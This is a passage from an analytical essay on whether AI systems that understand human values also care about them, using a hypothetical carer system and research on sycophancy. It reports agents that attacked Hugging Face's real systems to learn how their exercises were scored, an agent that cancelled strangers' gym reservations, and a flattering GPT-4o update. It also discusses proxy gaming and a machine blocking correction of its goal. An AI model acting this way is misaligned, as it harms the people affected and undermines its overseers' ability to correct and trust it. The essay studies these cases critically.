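Emotions also teach people. A man who forgets his mother's birthday and feels awful about it will probably remember next year. When a "guilty" vector becomes active in a deployed model, it doesn't change the model's weights, so nothing remains of it unless the model writes something down. Developers could in principle use the vectors during training, but Sofroniew and colleagues warn that punishing a model for expressing negative emotions might only teach it to hide them.

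Finally, fear protects the person who is afraid. If the model has no needs, its "afraid" vector doesn't protect it from any harm. This may not matter for a carer, since Ruth would rather have a system alarmed on her behalf than one worried about itself.

None of these experiments tested moral judgement directly. Koenigs's patients would be the closest human comparison, so one could suppress vectors such as "guilty", "compassionate" and "horrified" and see whether the model became more willing to smother the baby. If its verdicts stayed the same, the model would be judging without even the functional version of emotion, and a sentimentalist would have to say that it was only repeating what people had written. If its verdicts changed in the same way as the patients' did, the vectors would be doing part of what emotion does when people judge such cases. The same test on Ruth's record, with its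 three refused baths, would show whether the system still asked her what was wrong.

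## Understanding a value without being moved by it

Suppose Ruth's system works out that she refuses her baths because she is ashamed to undress for strangers. It even writes in its log that the agency is treating her badly. Then it confirms tomorrow's visit from another stranger, because its job is to fill gaps in the calendar. The log entry is correct, but it makes no difference to what the system does. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can make a moral judgement and be completely unmoved by it. People who worry about dangerous machines have had a similar argument, mostly without using the philosophers' terms.

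### Judgement and motivation

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. A man who thinks he ought to visit his mother can still spend Sunday watching football, but an internalist expects him to feel some pull towards visiting her, even if it's only a twinge of guilt. If he never felt any, the internalist would doubt that he sincerely thought he ought to visit. Many internalists limit the claim to people who are thinking rationally, so that a severely depressed person who feels no motivation isn't a counterexample.

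Motivational externalism is the view that someone can sincerely make a moral judgement without being motivated by it, because motivation comes from a separate desire. Externalists often describe an amoralist, who agrees that robbing widows is wrong but asks why he should care. Internalists usually answer that he means only that other people call it wrong. Psychopaths are the obvious real-life candidates for amoralists, but studies have not settled whether their moral judgements are like everyone else's.

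The philosopher Michael Smith supported internalism by pointing out that when people change their minds about what is right, their desires normally change too. If Ruth's daughter becomes convinced that she ought to let her mother garden, she will normally start wanting to let her. An externalist could explain this by saying the daughter has a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought this explanation misdescribes good people, who care directly about their mothers and friends and not just about doing the right thing. An externalist can reply that the daughter has both desires.

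In 2012, Nick Bostrom published the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. His best-known example is a machine that is far more intelligent than people and whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis implies only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

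A machine might understand a value without being moved by it even if internalists are right that judging you ought to do something gives you some motivation to do it. A clever machine might never make that judgment. Bostrom pointed out that a machine might plan very well and still lack whatever else it takes to grasp moral truths fully. It could also predict exactly what people would call wrong without judging anything wrong itself. Ruth's system needs only the belief that her daughter would call this neglect, and internalists don't think a belief about somebody else's opinion has to move anyone. Even a system that did judge for itself might have too little motivation to change its plans.

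Internalism is therefore less reassuring than it looks. An internalist can deny that the unmoved machine makes moral judgements, but the machine could still know enough to deceive people or look after them.

### The nanny with the dopamine drip

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the New Yorker that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such stories contradict themselves, because the machine is too clever for anyone to stop, yet it believes that benevolence might mean forcing people to accept something they violently object to. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this.

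Loosemore argues that the stories assume a machine that reasons with explicit statements, maximises a number and never second-guesses its conclusions. He imagines the programmers telling the nanny that its reasoning can go wrong and that the drip is a perfect example. The story works only if the nanny replies "I don't care." He doesn't believe a clever machine would say this, because it would know that its information is incomplete and that it has to cut its searches short. He expects it to notice the contradiction and repair itself.

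He recommends building machines from many small elements that adjust to one another under a large number of weak constraints. The system's values would then be spread across the whole network, so no single badly worded goal could ruin everything. He said that about seven billion people were working examples of this design, and that there were no examples of a general intelligence of the logical kind.

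Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had replied to an earlier version of the argument in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013). He agreed that a superintelligent machine would understand what people meant, perhaps better than they did. But he argued that programmers have to give the machine goals at the start, when neither they nor the machine fully understand human values. When the machine later understands those values, they are just more facts about the world, and it will act on them only if its goals already direct it to. The programmers also cannot tell it to adopt better goals once it is clever enough, because they would have to specify what counts as better.

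Similarly, people can understand that evolution made them without feeling any obligation to it. MIRI's 2017 research agenda points out that people can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without deciding that contraception is abhorrent.

A contributor to the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* found the weak point in Loosemore's imagined conversation. A machine can accept that its reasoning may be wrong without treating its goal as something that could be mistaken. Suppose the nanny's goal is to bring people's brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded happy state. The programmers could persuade it that it has the dose wrong, but not that the goal is wrong, because it has no other goal to check this one against. Similarly, no fact about Ruth would give a chess program a reason to stop trying for checkmate.

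So the nanny could say "I don't care" without making a logical error, and Loosemore was wrong to expect intelligence alone to repair a bad goal. But he was right that nobody has to build the nanny this way, since one could build a machine that has to ask people before it acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, worried that such a machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them say yes. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone's brain without checking first. Yudkowsky answers that programmers can get the checking instruction wrong too.

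Loosemore's preferred design also looks more realistic now than it did in 2014. Language models are much closer to his network of small elements than to his logical machine, and any recent one will explain why a dopamine drip isn't what people mean by happiness.

### A value function that people can read

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that the language model GPT-4 should lead some people at MIRI to change their minds about value identification. This was MIRI's term for the problem of specifying a function that takes any outcome and rates how good it is, roughly as people would judge it. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares illustrated the problem with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse gets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett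 replied that GPT-4 generally does what he intends, not just what he literally says, and answers ethical questions about as sensibly as an average person.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger responded, in Barnett's summary, that the warning had always been about getting a machine to care about human values, not to understand them. Barnett admits that this summary is a caricature. Soares had indeed written that most of the difficulty is in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, not in choosing what to point it at. But Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected machines to get this good at language so early.

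Barnett accepts that MIRI never predicted machines that couldn't understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His point is about something between understanding and caring, a value function that people can read and use. Understanding alone doesn't provide this, because a machine that understands what people value might still lie about it or stay silent. Barnett collects passages in which MIRI treated getting such a function as a hard problem in itself, including one from 2016 in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also notes that the genie in Bensinger's essay follows the function it was given too faithfully and ignores the intention behind it, so a better function would have helped.

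Ruth's daughter could use such a function without settling whether anything cares about her mother. Before the system acts, a second model could evaluate whether each plan would be good for Ruth. If it classifies a plan to send a fourth stranger as humiliating for her, ordinary software can block the booking. Developers already use a related idea in training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model evaluates answers against a list of written principles, and the company uses those evaluations to train it.

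This helps only if the second model's answers are honest and good enough. An average person's judgement has blind spots, and a system that searches hard for plans the second model will approve may find ones that exploit them, which is a risk with any proxy. Somebody also has to make the system obey the second model's answers. A clever system might get around the software that blocks its bookings, and MIRI says nobody knows how to train it not to try.

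Barnett has the stronger case about the history. MIRI described two difficulties, and language models have made one of them look much smaller. But that isn't evidence that the other is smaller too, unless understanding people's values tends to make a machine care about them.

### Whether understanding leads to caring

In "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017), the philosopher Steve Petersen gave a reason to think that a machine that understands human values might also be moved by them. He argued that human-friendly goals are too complicated to write down, so a superintelligence would have to learn them. Learning a goal like "take good care of her" means working out what it requires and making it fit with one's other aims, which involves reasoning about what to want. Petersen also argued that a superintelligence would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of others. It already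 has to consider the goals of its future self, which will be a somewhat different agent. It might then consider other agents' goals in the same way, which is a large part of ethics.

The argument doesn't apply to a machine with a simple goal, such as making paperclips. For complex goals, the first half of the argument is convincing. A system that already aims to do what Ruth's daughter meant will do it better as it understands more, and it may well discover that she meant more than preventing falls. But the system had that aim from the start, so understanding didn't produce the aim. The second half needs more support than the fact that the boundaries between agents are blurred. There may be no sharp line between Ruth's garden and her neighbour's where the hedge has died, but that doesn't make Ruth want to weed both. A superintelligence could notice that agents differ only by degrees and still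 give weight only to those most like itself. Reasoning that makes an agent's aims consistent needn't make them kind either, since a miser's aims can be consistent.

Ilya Sutskever's argument relies on empathy. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies should aim to build an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning anything that can feel. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about people, because the AI will be sentient too. He suggested that people have some empathy even for animals because the brain models others with the same circuit it uses to model itself, which is the most efficient way to do it.

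Some evidence of shared machinery in language models comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose emotion vectors represent both the user's emotions and those of the character the model is playing. But using shared machinery to represent someone's distress doesn't mean wanting it to stop. Most people eat pork, for example, even though they presumably model pigs with the same circuits they use for themselves.

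The argument also assumes that the AI will be sentient. If Ruth's system feels nothing, modelling her on itself could make it a worse carer, because being undressed by a stranger wouldn't bother it. If the system is sentient but has needs very unlike hers, it may sympathise mainly with machines like itself. Patel, the interviewer, pointed out that most sentient beings may eventually be AIs, so a machine that cared about all of them equally might not give people much weight. Sutskever granted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, and added that people might dislike the results if a sufficiently powerful system pursued it single-mindedly.

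Elsewhere in the interview he said he feels strongly that evolution built in people's concern for complicated social things, such as their standing with others, but he finds it mysterious how it did so. Caring about standing isn't the same as empathy, but if evolution had to build in one social concern separately, it may have had to build in others. In that case, a machine that modelled people perfectly could still lack those concerns.

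Heylighen denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models, because they learn knowledge and values from the same text. He thinks intelligence can't work without values. Any situation has too many possible consequences to examine one by one. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An intelligent agent has to ignore nearly all of them, and Heylighen argues that it uses its values to pick out the relevant ones. A model that has learned from human writing ignores what people would find monstrous. If someone asks it to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it won't propose using human flesh as raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes that a plausible next step.

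That is a good reason to think that language models don't resemble Bostrom's paperclip machine by default. It doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible. An agent can't ignore what is irrelevant without some purpose, but that purpose needn't be good. A burglar walking through Ruth's house also ignores nearly everything in it and is good at picking out what matters to him.

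Models also learn the values of cruel and criminal writers, and the prompt and later training influence which values shape their behaviour. Heylighen acknowledges that an AI trying to save its user from being fired might dig up material to blackmail the boss, and he relies on developers to prevent this with guardrails (training to refuse such things). If knowing human values led a model to adopt them as reliably as he suggests, developers would have much less need for guardrails.

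### Stated values and actual choices

A more modest test is whether language models choose in line with the values they profess. People often don't, and this mismatch is called the value-action gap. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in ten models and a group of Americans.

They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, security, self-direction and power. They measured professed values with a standard questionnaire of 40 short portraits, which asked everyone how much each portrait resembled them. To measure values in choices, they built a set of questions called VALACT-15K from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question describes a situation and offers four actions that each express a different value. The researchers recruited 55 people and analysed the answers of the 47 who passed enough attention checks.

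Every participant and model then had two profiles, one from the questionnaire and one from the choices, each with a score for every value. The correlation between the two profiles was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. So the models' stated values were a poor guide to their choices, and people's weren't much better.

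The gap may be weaker evidence about motivation than it seems, because the best advice may often have little to do with what the adviser values most. In one example, a separated mother is upset that her son's father is taking the boy to his new girlfriend's house, to play on a bouncy castle, without consulting her. She could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, concentrate on the boy's fun, or remind the father of their family traditions. Most sensible advisers would suggest the meeting, whatever their values. That might also explain why any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or above, and why the average person's choices were almost the same as the average model's. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time, which would lower the correlation between their values and their choices whatever they cared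 about.

Huang and colleagues also compared recognising a value with adopting it. When they asked four of the models to pick the action that best expressed a given value, they averaged 88.7% accuracy. When the models were asked to answer as someone who holds that value strongly, accuracy fell by as much as 6.6%, for one value in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop is small, and role-playing someone who holds a value isn't the same as holding it.

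In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) used 4,941 written dilemmas to test whether a model sticks to its values better if it reasons before answering. For each dilemma, a model first listed which of Schwartz's values its advice to the person should encourage or discourage. It then wrote the advice twice, once straight away and once after four steps of written reasoning. Another language model judged which values the advice expressed.

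The researchers scored how well the advice matched the stated values in 500 of the dilemmas. A perfect match would score 1, and random labels scored about 0.3.

| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning before answering made the match worse in three models and better in one. In GPT-4o, values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) were more likely to carry over. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later training teaches models to give safe, socially acceptable answers regardless of their reasoning.

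This is limited evidence against trusting a model's reasoning as a guide to its advice. Two of the models are small, GPT-4o is old, and Gemini-3-Flash, the only fairly recent one, improved. The researchers prompted the models to reason in four set steps, which may differ from the reasoning that developers train newer models to do. Advice can also leave out a value for good reasons. If Ruth asks whether to get a grab rail, the answer can be excellent without mentioning tradition.

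Neither study settles the dispute between internalists and externalists. An internalist expects a value judgment to bring some motivation, but not always enough to act on, and would point out that people don't always act on their values either. But a language model's statement that it values something is weak evidence that it will act accordingly. Choosing advice from a list is also very different from acting. When GPT-5 worked as an agent, it often helped with acts it had just condemned, though those acts harmed nobody.

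### Knowing that something is off limits

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be doing hacking exercises attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly seeking information about the program that would score their exercises. Many of the exercises were impossible because of errors, and the agents were looking for a way to pass anyway.

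The agents did recognise the limits they were crossing, at least in general terms. According to METR's summary, they joined in "despite recognizing that it was out of scope" for their tasks. The investigators based their account partly on the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on other AI agents, which were often unreliable. Recognising that something is out of scope also isn't quite the same as judging it wrong, since an agent could see the limit only as an obstacle.

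The incident still counts against any simple claim that models which learn values along with knowledge will act on those values. Heylighen expects a language model to choose each step of a plan partly because the step fits ordinary ethical norms. But hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems to find out how an exercise was scored, which doesn't fit those norms.

Not all of the agents joined the attack. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong picked out one that had called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. The reader wanted to know its name so that people could honour it. The exercises involved several different models, so this agent may have been trained differently from those that joined, or its reasoning may just have gone differently. It is the only agent in these cases that judged the attack to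 be wrong and acted on that judgement.

Refusing may be the most important thing for a safe machine to get right. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that this depends less on a system's long-term aims than on a firm disposition to reject options such as breaking out of its limits. It adds that this approach would probably tolerate more error than trying to give a machine exactly the right ultimate goals.

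Ruth would want her system to have that disposition. It should refuse to sedate her, for example, even if sedation would prevent every fall. But that alone wouldn't make the system a good carer. A system that only turned down terrible options could still send strangers to her door every morning, record each of her refusals accurately, and never ask her what was wrong.

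## How a misunderstood value leads to harmful improvements

A system that refused every terrible option could still make Ruth's life worse by trying to improve it. Her daughter asked for good care, and the system has to turn that request into a goal, which it can get wrong in at least four ways.

### Four mistakes about Ruth's care

The simplest mistake is to pursue a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Nobody can measure good care directly, but sensors can count falls. Suppose the system tries to minimize that count. It encourages Ruth to stay in her armchair and has everything delivered. After three months it reports no falls, but her legs are now so weak that she can hardly get to the kitchen. Her daughter wanted fewer falls only because she wanted her mother to be well.

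A proxy can also keep a system stuck at a halfway stage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple model in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but the system must then wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose an afternoon in the garden is worth 100 points to Ruth, but she then needs 50 days to recover before the next one. That averages about 2 points a day. Her balance exercises only help her get back to the garden, so they should earn nothing. If a designer awards 5 points for each day of exercises to encourage them, the system scores best by keeping her exercising forever.

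A system can also leave a value out. Suppose it does aim to keep Ruth strong and well, but its goal doesn't include her having company or doing things for herself. It hires a gardener and has a courier bring the compost her neighbour used to carry round. Each change makes her slightly safer but takes away something she enjoyed.

The system might instead be right about what is good for Ruth but wrong about who decides. She may be happier sleeping downstairs, but if the system has movers carry her bed down while she is at the dentist, she will come home to find her house rearranged without her permission. More knowledge of what is good for her wouldn't prevent this.

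Finally, a system can change Ruth to fit its goal. Suppose the goal is to stop her being sad. She says good morning to her husband's ashes every day, and sometimes she cries. The system could hide his photographs, steer conversations away from him, and eventually persuade a doctor to prescribe a drug that stopped her missing him. On Helm's account, caring about someone includes being upset when harm comes to them, so taking away her capacity to grieve would take away part of her love. Relieving grief isn't always wrong. If she hadn't slept properly for months, she might want help with that and still want to miss him.

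Changing Ruth is harder to detect than the other mistakes because she may not complain afterwards. She can say she is miserable if she is stuck in an armchair, but if she has been changed so that she no longer misses her husband, she may say she has never felt better.

### Twelve hours of Ruth's day

A small calculation shows how leaving out a value does its damage. Suppose the system plans Ruth's 12 waking hours. It gives s hours to safety (resting, balance exercises and health checks), c hours to company, and a hours to autonomy, which here means doing things for herself. Her good is:

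√s + √c + √a, where s + c + a = 12

Because of the square roots, the first hour of anything adds the most to her good. The first hour of company adds 1, but the fifth adds 0.24.

Before the system arrives, Ruth spends 2 hours on safety, 5 on company and 5 on autonomy, so her good is 1.41 + 2.24 + 2.24 = 5.89. The system's goal includes only safety, so it maximises √s. Suppose it takes the extra time for safety equally from company and autonomy.

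| Safety | Company | Autonomy | System's score (√s) | Ruth's good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.41 | 5.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.45 | 5.91 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 5.16 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

The system's score rises at every step. Ruth's well-being also rises at first, because two hours of safety was too little. Even at six hours she is slightly better off than when the system arrived, so her daughter would have good reason to leave it running if she checked then. About two thirds of the fall in Ruth's well-being from the best day to the worst comes in the last step, when she loses her last hour with other people and her last hour of doing anything for herself.

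Changing Ruth to fit the goal would change the formula for her good. If the system could stop her wanting company and independence, her good would be just √s, and 12 hours of safety would be the best day she could have.

### When an incomplete goal is certain to do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this happens in general. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The person gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps improving its score on that goal.

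They first show that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If one of them were any higher, the machine could reduce it a little and use the resources to raise something that counts towards its score, so it wouldn't have finished. This is why Ruth ends up with no company and no autonomy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that whether such a state is bad depends on how bad the minimum is.

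Their main theorem is about losses without limit. Pick any level of well-being, however low. The machine will eventually push the person below it, whichever attributes the goal mentions, if two conditions hold:

1. For every level of well-being, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set, which means one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
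2. At least one attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough.

If the first condition fails, harm is no longer certain. A machine could then pursue at least one incomplete goal to the limit while the person's well-being kept returning to some fixed level. For example, if Ruth's good were s + c + a, an hour of safety would always be worth as much as the hour of company it replaced, and her good would be 12 however the system divided her day.

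The second condition fails in the original example because Ruth can't have fewer than zero hours of company. Her good therefore can't fall below 3.46 as long as the system fills her 12 hours. Savings, however, can fall below zero, so a system that ignored them could take her further and further into debt.

The theorem also describes a machine that never stops optimising. A system with the same incomplete goal that stopped at four hours of safety would have done Ruth some good. So the theorem doesn't show that every incomplete goal is harmful. This matters because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell doubt that anyone can write a complete one. Their example is a website that recommends content and has four aims: advertising revenue, good-quality engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Whichever two the designers put in the goal, the total value eventually falls below where it started.

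They suggest two remedies. One is to make the machine keep everything outside its goal constant, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. That would protect Ruth's five hours of company and five of autonomy, but safety would also have to stay at two, and she would miss the improvement to 6.00. The designers would also need a way to protect things they hadn't thought of, which is difficult.

The other remedy is to keep revising the goal. Ruth's daughter could tell the system to work on safety until the day was evenly divided, then change its instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if the machine doesn't waste resources, doesn't change things faster than people can react, and doesn't stop them from changing its goal. The daughter would still have to check on her mother herself, because the system's score would improve every week whether or not her mother was better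 off.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that grants wishes without understanding them. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Suppose you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your elderly mother is inside. The device doesn't accept English, so you select her from a photograph and tell it to maximize her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

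You could add a rule against explosions, but your mother might then leave the building by falling from a second-storey window and breaking her neck. Yudkowsky argues that the list of rules would never end, because you also want her alive, unhurt, not traumatised and still in touch with the people she knows. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. A human rescuer doesn't need the list, because it would never occur to them to blow up the building.

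The thought experiment assumes a machine that understands nothing, can bring about almost anything physically possible, and has a goal that refers only to distance. Language models don't fit the first assumption, since any recent one could explain what is wrong with the explosion. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky said the story is about how complicated human values are, and so how much a machine would have to care about before a wish was safe. He said it isn't literally about AI and was never meant to show that a machine couldn't understand those values.

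Even so, software that understands English can do something similar on a small scale. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) mentions an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The paper proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. Such a measure would help because we can't judge from a few striking incidents how often agents act this way. It isn't clear that the gym agent misunderstood the request. It may have been able to explain why nobody would want it to cancel a stranger's booking, and done it anyway.

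### A future without novelty

In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a machine with every human value except a liking for novelty. Such a machine might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. He and Nate Soares return to the idea in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't think this future is plausible, because engineers skilled enough to give a machine every value but one could almost certainly also keep it from acting until they had added the last. The example is meant to show that a machine could share most of our values and still produce a catastrophe.

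It assumes that the machine is powerful enough to get exactly what it wants and can leave people out of the decision. It also makes an assumption about how values combine, which Ruth's case illustrates. If the system left out only company and split her day evenly between safety and autonomy, her good would be √6 + √6 = 4.90. That is worse than 6.00 but far from worthless, because her values add up and more of one partly makes up for the loss of another. If they multiplied instead, and her good was the cube root of s × c × a, a day without company would be worth nothing, however safe and independent she was.

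So a missing value ruins everything only if the other values depend on it. Over thousands of years, it is quite plausible that they depend on novelty, since friendship or discovery would be worth little if it meant repeating the same afternoon. This is less plausible for Ruth, who may have eaten the same breakfast for forty years and prefer it that way.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that a machine that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change people in some ways first. They compare it to conservationists, who might remove agonising parasites from nature if they could. The machine would then be making the same mistake with everyone that a system makes with Ruth when it stops her grieving.

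### "With Folded Hands"

The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), called humanoids, understand people much better than the Outcome Pump does. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in a small town, offer their services, and do all the work very well. They also stop people from driving, using sharp tools or doing anything else that might hurt them.

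With nothing left to do, people become miserable. Because unhappiness is a kind of harm, the humanoids treat it with drugs or brain surgery. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy them and fails. The humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, believing he only imagined inventing them. The main character, Underhill, sees this and assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy.

The story shows how one mistake leads to another. The Directive leaves out people's wish to do things for themselves, so protecting them makes them unhappy. Giving people back their tools would cure the unhappiness but put them in danger, so the humanoids can only cure it by changing the people. Ruth's system could follow the same path if its goal were to keep her both safe and cheerful, because once it had taken away the garden, it would have to stop her from being upset about it.

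Williamson assumes that the humanoids are sincere, that nobody can resist them, and that nobody can change the Directive. Sledge made it unchangeable because he was afraid that people would misuse the robots. Otherwise, the town could have complained about the sharp tools and had the Directive amended, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. (Loosemore and Bensinger disagree about whether machines this clever would see their own error.) The story is therefore weak as a prediction, but it is still a good description of a carer who takes every sign of unhappiness as a reason for more care.

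### The update that flattered everyone

No machine has yet had the humanoids' power, but companies have already improved a system's score while making the system worse for its users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

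OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up is usually a fairly good proxy for a helpful answer, but people also give one when a model tells them what they want to hear.

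OpenAI's tests didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, so it had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions, and it chose the numbers. Ruth's daughter would be in the same position if the fall count looked excellent and only the neighbour thought something was wrong.

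Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals" from those the company wanted. Whether a tendency to flatter amounts to a goal is debatable, but the behaviour seems to have been a mistake by OpenAI's own standards, since its written rules for its models discourage sycophancy. People could correct the mistake within days because they could still change the system.

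### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects on users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. (This appears to mean percentage points, since it matches the average gap across the study's three sets of questions.) One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models still took the author's side in 51% of them.

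Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set it up either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel.

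People nevertheless rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some described the model as "objective" or "fair".

An important weakness, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Part of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving version making people feel guilty rather than the sycophantic one making them stubborn. The study also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they apologised a week later. An earlier version of the paper dates from October 2025, so the results don't show how more recent models behave. According to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Anthropic and OpenAI responded by pointing to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

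A half-point drop could matter for someone like Ruth. Suppose she shouts at her daughter over the key to the garden shed, then tells the system about it. The system says she was quite right to stand up for herself. Ruth feels better and doesn't ring her daughter that evening or the next. The sycophantic answers in the study were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, here the daughter's fear of another fall.

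### Training models to sound warm

Developers might hope to make a system more caring by making it sound warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this changes. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the new replies and asked the models questions with checkable answers, including some about medicine and conspiracy theories.

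The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Errors also increased when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry and agrees that the Earth is flat.

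Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warmth was therefore probably responsible, although the two styles may have differed in other ways. All five models date from 2024, and a developer who trained for warmth and accuracy together might avoid the problem.

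Cheng and colleagues found that a friendlier tone made no difference to people's judgements of their own quarrels, which seems to conflict with these results. But their study changed only the tone of each answer and kept the substance fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to teach the models only a tone, and the substance changed too. A warm tone may therefore be harmless in itself, even though training a model to use one is risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more sycophantic when researchers strengthened its "loving" vector, which fits this explanation.

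### Whether these are commercial choices

One could object that companies sell chatbots that agree with people because agreement keeps customers coming back, so none of this shows a failure to understand anything. In Harvard Gazette's *‘If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring’*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz says that training chatbots to seem empathetic may be smart business because it keeps people engaged. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, makes a similar complaint on Harvard Thinking. A chatbot that relieves loneliness for an evening but not the next morning looks to him like an addictive product that a very rich company encourages people to use.

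Much of this is true. OpenAI released its update despite the testers' doubts because users liked it, and Cheng and colleagues think that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. If the problem is mainly what companies choose to reward, a model with a deeper understanding of care wouldn't solve it, because the company could train that model to flatter people more skilfully.

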